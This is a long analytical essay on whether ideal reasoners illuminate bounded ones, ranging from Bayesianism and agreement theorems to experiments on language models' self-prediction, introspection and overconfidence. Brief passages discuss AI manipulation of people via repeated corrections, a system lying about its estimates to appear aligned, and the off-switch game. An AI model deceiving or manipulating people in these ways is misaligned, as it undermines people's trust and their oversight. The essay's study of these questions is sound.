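Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that ideal reasoners may teach us little about real ones. Ngo disputes the view that we should understand less capable agents by comparing them to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Ngo's example is a version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which consists of one gigantic table listing the best response to every series of inputs over the next million years. Blockhead would act exactly like an ideal superintelligent agent for all that time, but studying it would tell us nothing about thinking, because it only looks up answers. Similarly, a learner that uses Solomonoff's prior simulates every possible universe, which no real reasoner does even approximately.

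In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares the set S of strategies that a real agent could carry out with the rule R, "search through all of S and follow whatever has worked best". R does about as well as the best strategy in S, but R is usually not in S. In Solomonoff's theory, R is uncomputable, although every strategy in S is computable. In logical induction, the traders run in polynomial time, but the market that combines them takes longer.

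Even if averaging over several models is a good idea, any averaging that a real machine can do is already part of some strategy in S, so we learn from R only about the extra benefit of averaging on a scale that no machine can manage. A strong chess player's moves may resemble those of someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by their results, but the player is not following that rule, even roughly. nostalgebraist compares such theories to the advice "do the most rational thing, and also, remember to stay hydrated". Sensible people seem to follow this advice, but its first half alone accounts for what they do.

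Shannon's method looks like a counterexample, as a commenter pointed out in a discussion of MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* on the forum LessWrong. Searching to the end of the game is impossible, but searching a few moves ahead and then estimating works well. nostalgebraist answered that one can approach the same ideal by many routes, and that stopping early works well on some and badly on others. Two series for π illustrate this:

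4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …

3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + 4/(6×7×8) − …

Both series get as close to π as we like if we add enough terms. After ten terms, the first gives 3.042 and the second 3.142, and π is about 3.1416. Their shared limit cannot explain this difference.

nostalgebraist is right about this, and it gives us something to check. To use a theorem about the limit, we need to know how large the error is after a realistic amount of computing. Logical induction provides no such figure for any finite number of days. Shannon's shortened search didn't come with one either, but programmers could find out how well it worked by letting programs play.

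One critic of Ngo replied that the equations of thermodynamics don't by themselves make a car's engine more efficient, but a good engine designer still knows about the Carnot engine, an imaginary engine with the highest possible efficiency. Another noted that Ngo's argument would also rule out judging algorithms by how they behave on very large inputs, which computer scientists do all the time. A third reader answered that people should check whether this method works each time they apply it to something new. For example, some of the fastest known ways of multiplying enormous tables of numbers are useless for tables of any practical size. Ngo conceded that it was not obvious in advance that judging algorithms this way would work.

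A software engineer in the same discussion described a case where the ideal helped. A large company's spelling checker was in effect combining prior probabilities with evidence, but its code was spread over many files and nobody there still knew that it worked this way. The engineer worked out the formula and noticed that it had two exponents that differed for no good reason. Earlier programmers had chosen the values that scored best in tests, but the test data overlapped with the data used to fit them. Correcting this improved the checker considerably. Ngo's objection does not apply here because the program was doing the kind of calculation that Bayes' theorem describes.

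Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence has simple laws. Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation, with evolutionary fitness, which depends on countless details of an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness and called the opposite view "realism about rationality". Demski replied that the distinction makes little difference, because biologists needed the theory of evolution even though fitness is messy.

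In a comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo reported now holding a view very close to the one Ngo had criticized earlier. Altair defends studying agents mathematically without running experiments, as Alan Turing studied computation. An anonymous critic objected that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Cole Wyeth offered a small piece of evidence for the theory, a prediction that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data generated by Solomonoff's prior without extra training, which apparently they are. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, but the theory needs such tests on limited systems.

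### When coming closer to an ideal makes things worse

*Against strong bayesianism* also contains a dialogue in which Alice tries to be more like an ideal Bayesian and Bob repeatedly stops her. An ideal Bayesian never reconsiders old evidence, because it has already drawn every conclusion the evidence supports. It considers every far-fetched hypothesis, and each of its hypotheses describes the whole universe. It gains nothing from making predictions in advance, since it can judge a hypothesis just as fairly after seeing the evidence. Alice would reason worse if she copied any of these habits.

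Economists call this pattern the theory of the second best. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may do harm. Suppose a monopoly keeps its prices high and its factories pollute a river. Competition would normally help, but if nobody can stop the pollution, lower prices may lead to more production and a dirtier river.

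The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave an example about a single agent in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts, he will never get around to writing the review. Let us give the outcomes these values:

| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, so that someone else writes it | 6 |
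| Accepts and never writes it | 0 |

An ideal agent would agree to write the review and then write it. If the professor copies only the first step, agreeing but never writing, he gets the worst outcome. If the probability that he would write the review is p, accepting has an expected value of 10p. Declining is worth 6, so he should accept only if p is above 0.6.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar case, in which you are invited to an ex-partner's wedding. It would be best to go and be pleasant, but if you went, you would get drunk and ruin the day. Possibilists think you should accept because you could behave well if you chose to, while actualists think you should decline because you wouldn't. Possibilists may be right about blame, but actualists give better advice to someone who cannot control what they will do later.

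Wyeth's swimmer faces the same kind of choice. AIXI would jump in, but imitating AIXI could be fatal for an agent that might not carry out its plan.

An agent can also benefit from moving closer to an ideal without reaching it. The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, has studied when it helps to make one's credences less incoherent but not fully coherent. On suitable measures, moving straight toward the nearest coherent credences makes an agent more accurate whatever the facts are, and reduces what a bookmaker can win from it. The table gives the inaccuracy and betting loss for the agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. Inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, so lower is better, and the loss is on a pair of $100 tickets.

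| Credences | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.1525 | 1.0525 | $5.00 |
| 0.7375 and 0.2875 | 0.1516 | 1.0516 | $2.50 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.1513 | 1.0513 | $0 |

Each step improves every column, though the direction of the step matters. If the agent lowered only its first credence, to 0.70, its credences would be coherent, but its score would rise to 0.18 if the claim were true.

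The agent can find the right direction here with simple arithmetic, but Ada cannot do the same for a distant digit of π. If she copies a logically omniscient agent's certainty by guessing, she scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so she averages 0.5, where lower is better. With a credence of ½ in the digit being 1, she always scores 0.25. So an agent can safely approximate an ideal if it can tell which changes bring it closer in the relevant respect, but copying the ideal agent's most visible features is much riskier.

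### How long would it take to agree?

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. If their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

For example, a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes in a row, and is actually in box 1. Ann knows which half of the row it is in. Bob can see only whether it is in box 4. They take turns announcing their credence that the ball is in one of the two end boxes.

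| Announcement | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|
| Ann: ½ | Nothing, since Ann would say ½ for either half |
| Bob: ⅓ | The ball is not in box 4, which Ann already knew |
| Ann: ½ | The ball is not in box 3, or Ann would now have said 0 |
| Bob: ½ | They agree |

Aumann's theorem gives no bound on the length of such a conversation, but in 2004 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved one. Two reasoners with a common prior need at most about 1/(δε²) messages to agree to within ε with a failure probability of at most δ, however much each of them knows. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 1/(0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000 messages, up to a constant factor.

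Aaronson also found a way for bounded agents to imitate this conversation so well that nobody reading it could tell them from ideal Bayesians. The method's running time does not grow exponentially with how much the agents know, but it does grow exponentially with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the margin. When ε is 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, so no real agent could use the method.

In 2003, Robin Hanson asked whether limited computing power excuses disagreement. He considered agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but make errors because their computing power is limited. Hanson proved that if they pass certain easy consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a claim only if they also disagree about how large someone's errors are on average. Two doctors who persistently disagree about a scan would therefore also have to disagree about which of them tends to misjudge scans, and neither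 doctor's private information about this patient is relevant to that. This part of Aumann's conclusion holds for limited agents, though it doesn't help the doctors find out which of them is wrong.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior, since people and AI systems can hardly be expected to start with the same beliefs about every task. In Nayebi's framework, alignment means that all the agents come to give nearly the same estimates of how well each objective is met. For two agents and one task, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

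D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states of the task. With the same margins as before, the second term is 40,000. The first is usually far larger. A task that depends on 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵, and at one message per second that many messages would take more than 35 million years.

This number of messages is always enough, but particular tasks may need far fewer. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that agents cannot avoid the extra messages needed when there are exponentially many tasks or agents. That bound also holds for limited agents, because an unbounded agent could imitate any conversation that a limited one can have. The framework assumes that the agents want to agree. A system that lies about its estimates could satisfy the definition without sharing anyone's goals.

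Many limits on computing time rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's proof of October 2026 refuted, so researchers have to find other support for them or give them up. Limits on the number of messages do not depend on the hypothesis, and some limits on time have been proved without it. A diagonal argument much like Turing's shows that some problems take exponential time whatever method we use. One is perfect play in chess on boards of any size, with no limit on the length of a game. Nayebi finds that limited computing and noisy messages make agreement exponentially slower still, but that analysis uses a particular procedure based on random sampling, and another procedure might be faster.

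### Impossible in general, easy in practice

Treating an impossibility theorem as a practical limit is equally mistaken. For example, no program can shorten every file without losing information. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits but only 1,023 shorter strings, including the empty one, so the ten-bit strings cannot all have different shorter codes. Yet people compress files every day, as another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* pointed out, because photographs and recordings contain regularities that random strings lack.

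The same question came up in a debate about chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent agent can predict. Their main example is the weather. More than about ten days ahead, detailed forecasts are less accurate than a guess based on past weather at that time of year.

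Suppose errors double every two days, and a forecast is useless once its error reaches 1. An initial error of 1/32 takes five doublings to reach 1, so the forecast lasts ten days. Making the initial error about a thousand times smaller adds ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold reduction adds only 20 more. Quantum uncertainty also limits how small the initial error can be.

Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that an intelligent agent can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how many rainy days to expect in a month, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They also suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

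Readers who discussed *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong agreed with the title but rejected most of what seemed to follow from it. One pointed out that an AI could be far more capable than people and still fall far short of omniscience. For example, trillions of very able workers thinking at 100 times human speed still could not forecast next month's weather.

Another objection was that agents rarely need long forecasts, because they can act. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is manageable, without calculating where it will be in a minute. Suppose a system's deviation from its target doubles every second. If we leave the system alone, a deviation of 0.01 grows to 1.28 in seven seconds. But if we measure the deviation every second to within 0.01 and correct it, it never exceeds 0.02. We can therefore control the system indefinitely, even though we can't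 predict far ahead where it would go without us.

Control of this kind lasts only while the corrections continue. One participant concluded that if an AI had to keep adjusting its influence on someone, a stay in the countryside away from the AI might be enough to undo the effect. Others may also be making their own corrections, or acting at random so that nobody can anticipate them. These things limit manipulation, but much less than Heninger and Johnson suggest, because a swindler can succeed without knowing exactly what the victim will do.

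### How much does an argument depend on its idealization?

Arguments about AI differ in how quickly they fail when we relax their assumptions. The off-switch game, which Nayebi discusses as a special case of the agreement framework, fails gradually. In this game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot thinks its action would be worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6, and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always knows best, waiting is worth 6, because she allows the action only when it helps. A robot that cares about what she wants will therefore wait and let her decide.

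Real people make mistakes. If a person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. The argument therefore still holds for a fallible person if the robot can learn enough from her decisions about what is good for her. The robot must also be unsure at the start what the action is worth. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, waiting could not improve the outcome and could make it worse.

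The table lists the idealizations behind some common arguments about advanced AI, and what we can still conclude without them.

| Argument | Idealization it needs | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| A capable agent will obey the probability laws, or bookmakers will exploit it | Logical omniscience | It should avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers who calculate quickly |
| A universal learner will come to predict whatever world it is in | Unlimited computing and a grain of truth | It can learn patterns among its hypotheses, which may not include its equals |
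| An agent cannot justify trusting a successor as capable as itself | Reliance on proof within one formal system | It may trust the successor on the basis of probabilities, under strong assumptions |
| People cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent system | None, since the argument is about bounded agents | They may still be able to predict the result |
| Programs that can read each other's code will cooperate | Enough time to finish a search for proofs | They may cooperate if each thinks the other's cooperation likely enough |
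| People and AI systems will agree if they keep talking | A common prior and honest messages | They may agree, but only after far too many messages |
| An AI that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off | People who always know what is good for them | It will do so if people make few enough mistakes |
| An AI should do what people would want if they were fully informed | Full information, and values that do not depend on the order of learning | It can avoid what nearly all of a person's idealized selves would reject |
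| A superintelligence could foresee everyone's reactions and plan around them | Almost perfect knowledge of the present | It could steer events by making frequent corrections |

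## How well do current AI systems know and predict themselves?

Large language models are bounded reasoners that can answer questions about themselves in plain English, so researchers can test them against several of the ideals. A language model is a neural network that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, doing a fixed amount of calculation for each. Experimenters can record or change the intermediate results of this calculation, which are numbers called activations. They can also ask a model in one conversation to predict what it will do, then see what it does in another. Unlike a person, the model normally won't remember the prediction.

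### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model knows things about itself that an equally well-informed observer does not. A model might have to continue the series 1, 4, 6 in one conversation and, in another, predict whether its continuation would be even or odd. Other questions asked it to predict the second character of its answer, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

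Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They also tested whether a model can predict itself better than another model can, by training GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama 70B's behavior as Llama had received. Llama's predictions of its own behavior were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed to match.

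Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then read off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method fails for long answers, such as stories. A model normally writes a story one word at a time, and each word depends on the earlier ones, so to foresee the ending it would have to fit hundreds of rounds of calculation into one. This is a computational limit, like the one that stops an agent from running a full copy of itself. No theorem rules out an accurate forecast of an ordinary answer, because the forecast doesn't affect the answer. A prompt that told the model to predict its own answer and then do the opposite would be more like the lamp box.

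A model may have an advantage in predicting itself without looking inward, because models trained on different texts have different habits and each may find its own easier to predict. Song and co-authors tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) by asking models whether sentences were grammatical and comparing the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences as text. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match another model's. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage. This is compatible with Binder's result, since Binder's models needed training before they could predict themselves well.

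Song and co-authors also examined a claim about *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Some models can estimate their own temperature from a text they have just written. This need not be self-knowledge, because, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, a different model that reads the same prompt and text can estimate it just as accurately. The software applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, so the network never receives the setting and can only infer it from the resulting words. A bigger network built the same way would have the same limitation.

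Models also do badly on some questions about themselves that need little calculation. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that even the most capable models tested had trouble anticipating which requests they would refuse and which questions they would find hard. When asked to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer, nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

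A model can meet this request even though it must know the answer to supply it. For example, a model with a calculator could multiply two long primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. It would know the answer because it chose the primes, but in a fresh conversation it would see only the product and would probably have to guess. So neither a theorem nor a lack of computing power explains this failure. The models apparently had not learned to distinguish what they know now from what they would know in a fresh conversation.

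### Noticing an inserted concept

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to change a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran this test on the company's model Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first appeared in 2025). He took a pattern of activations that represents a concept and added it to Claude's activations, having told Claude only that a researcher may inject "thoughts" in some trials.

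In an example reported by VentureBeat, the injected pattern represented text in capital letters, and Claude replied that it noticed a thought related to "LOUD" or "SHOUTING". Claude succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and in trials without an injection it consistently reported nothing unusual. It replied before the concept could have affected its writing, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

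A very simple mechanism could do the same. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about the model's thoughts. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

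Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, two models that anyone can download, reproduced Lindsey's result when their only options were to report an injection or nothing. But they often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. When they could also report that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen strongly favored reporting nothing. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may notice only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Singh and colleagues had no access to the version of Claude that Lindsey tested, which might do better.

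Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Llama learned from examples to sort sentences by a feature of its own activations. A simple classifier given only the words of the sentences did at least as well. When they chose a feature unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

Models give better evidence of self-knowledge when they correctly report facts about themselves that they could not have read anywhere. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models then reported these weights accurately. But they may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training and recalled them, rather than observing how they decide.

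Breuer's theorem implies that no model can completely report its present state, but a model could still notice one large change. Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models to tell an injection from a strange prompt, so their failure to do so most likely comes from how they were trained. Training can also make a self-report less trustworthy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes interviews in which the model often said it might be giving positive answers about its circumstances only because it had been trained to.

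### Forecasting success

An agent deciding whether to attempt a task needs to know how likely it is to succeed. Some of this information is present in a model before it starts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations, before it had written anything, whether it would solve a mathematics or programming problem. Models' stated forecasts are usually too optimistic.

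Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three companies to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling them apart, but successive Claude models improved.

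In a second experiment, each model was offered nine tasks in sequence. It earned $1 if it accepted a task and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. Accepting a task with probability p of success earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model should accept when p is above ½. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that always expected an 80 per cent chance of success would accept every task, expecting to earn 60 cents on each, but would earn nothing on average. A model that knew in advance which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

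GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident after seeing its own failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the offers and made a growing profit, mostly because it became more cautious. It hardly got better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models' choices roughly maximized expected utility given their forecasts, so the forecasts caused most of the losses.

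*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that an agent's forecasts improve as it works, using 100 difficult software tasks. While one agent worked, another agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. A third agent then reviewed the finished work. The table gives the average forecasts.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Forecast three quarters of the way through | Forecast on reviewing the result |
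|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The forecasts of success fell during the work, but by about as much for tasks that succeeded as for tasks that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting failure. The reviewers then became confident again when they saw plausible code.

A model's average forecast does not show how well it can tell successes from failures. When GPT-5.2-Codex made forecasts before the work began, a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it reviewed finished work, the figure was 58 per cent. The other two models also did slightly better beforehand, although these differences could be due to chance.

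A simple statistical correction that lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts to fit its record reduced its average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Overconfidence this easy to correct cannot come from a limit proved by a theorem or from a lack of computing power, and training is the most likely cause. The correction does not change which tasks get the higher forecasts, so the 58 per cent figure stays the same. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs also lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for good and bad work alike. It lowered the other two models' forecasts more for bad work than for good, though this difference could again be due to chance.

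Limited computing probably explains part of what remains. An agent may be able to find out whether a bug is easy to fix only by trying to fix it. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were on average 77 per cent confident of success but succeeded only 31 per cent of the time. Their confidence predicted the result well only near the end.

A more recent test, in Anthropic's system card, uses factual questions rather than long tasks. Models answer from memory or decline to answer, and their score is the proportion of correct answers minus the proportion of wrong ones. Barkan's job offers had the same incentives. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, so at most 21.5 per cent of its answers were wrong. It declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, for nearly the same score. The additional answers were therefore right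 about half the time, the rate at which answering and declining have the same expected score.

### Answering close variants of a question

A logically omniscient agent would never answer a question correctly and then miss an easy variant of it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this. They wrote 544 prompts, all easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

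The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Each of the five got at least one answer right in every group, but the average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. For the least reliable of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

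Any reasoner that makes occasional mistakes will show some drop. If a model has an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each answer, it gets four in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent. For the best models, the result is therefore better evidence of occasional, unrelated mistakes than of an inability to see that the variants are alike. Kelly and colleagues also selected their original questions because at least one model had failed them, so the error rates are weak evidence about easy questions in general.

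Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text. More computing when answering can therefore fix some mistakes, but misreading a picture mostly comes from how the model was built and trained.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Obeying the laws of probability exactly would require logical omniscience, but many of their requirements are easy to meet. One is that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. People often break this rule when B makes a story more vivid. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that, in English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, while Mistral Large broke it in 10 per cent of cases.

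The same models did much worse on a less famous requirement, that a forecast should keep moving in one direction as a relevant factor gets stronger. Their forecasts reversed direction in 28 to 33 per cent of the English comparisons. For Gemini Flash 3, the rate was 33 per cent in English and 47 per cent in Japanese, even though the translated questions had the same logical implications. The conjunction rule appears in many textbooks and articles, so the models may have learned to recognize questions that test it without learning to keep their probabilities consistent in general.

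*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models give to a claim and its negation add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the deviation was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in words and 0.293 when they were read from the probabilities it gave to its first word. An agent that bet at prices with a deviation of 0.122 would lose $12.20 on a pair of $100 tickets, one on the claim and one on its negation. A model built to output probabilities did better, with a deviation of 0.064. Limited computing power doesn't explain these deviations well, because subtracting a number from 1 takes very little computation. It is also unclear which of Qwen's two sets of numbers should count as its credences, whereas an idealized agent has only one set.

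A harder test uses the law of total probability, which says that

P(E) = P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)

Let H mean that the opponent is prepared and E mean that the reply is quick. The chess player's credences then give P(E) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If she had expected a quick reply with probability 0.7, her credences would have been incoherent.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this test to seven leading models and found that the most coherent did about 4.5 times better than the least. Reasoning time made no difference to a model's coherence, which suggests that more computing alone would not solve the problem. The incoherence persisted on particular questions, where the models' probabilities also tended to be further from the truth. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can therefore use the test to find forecasts that need checking.
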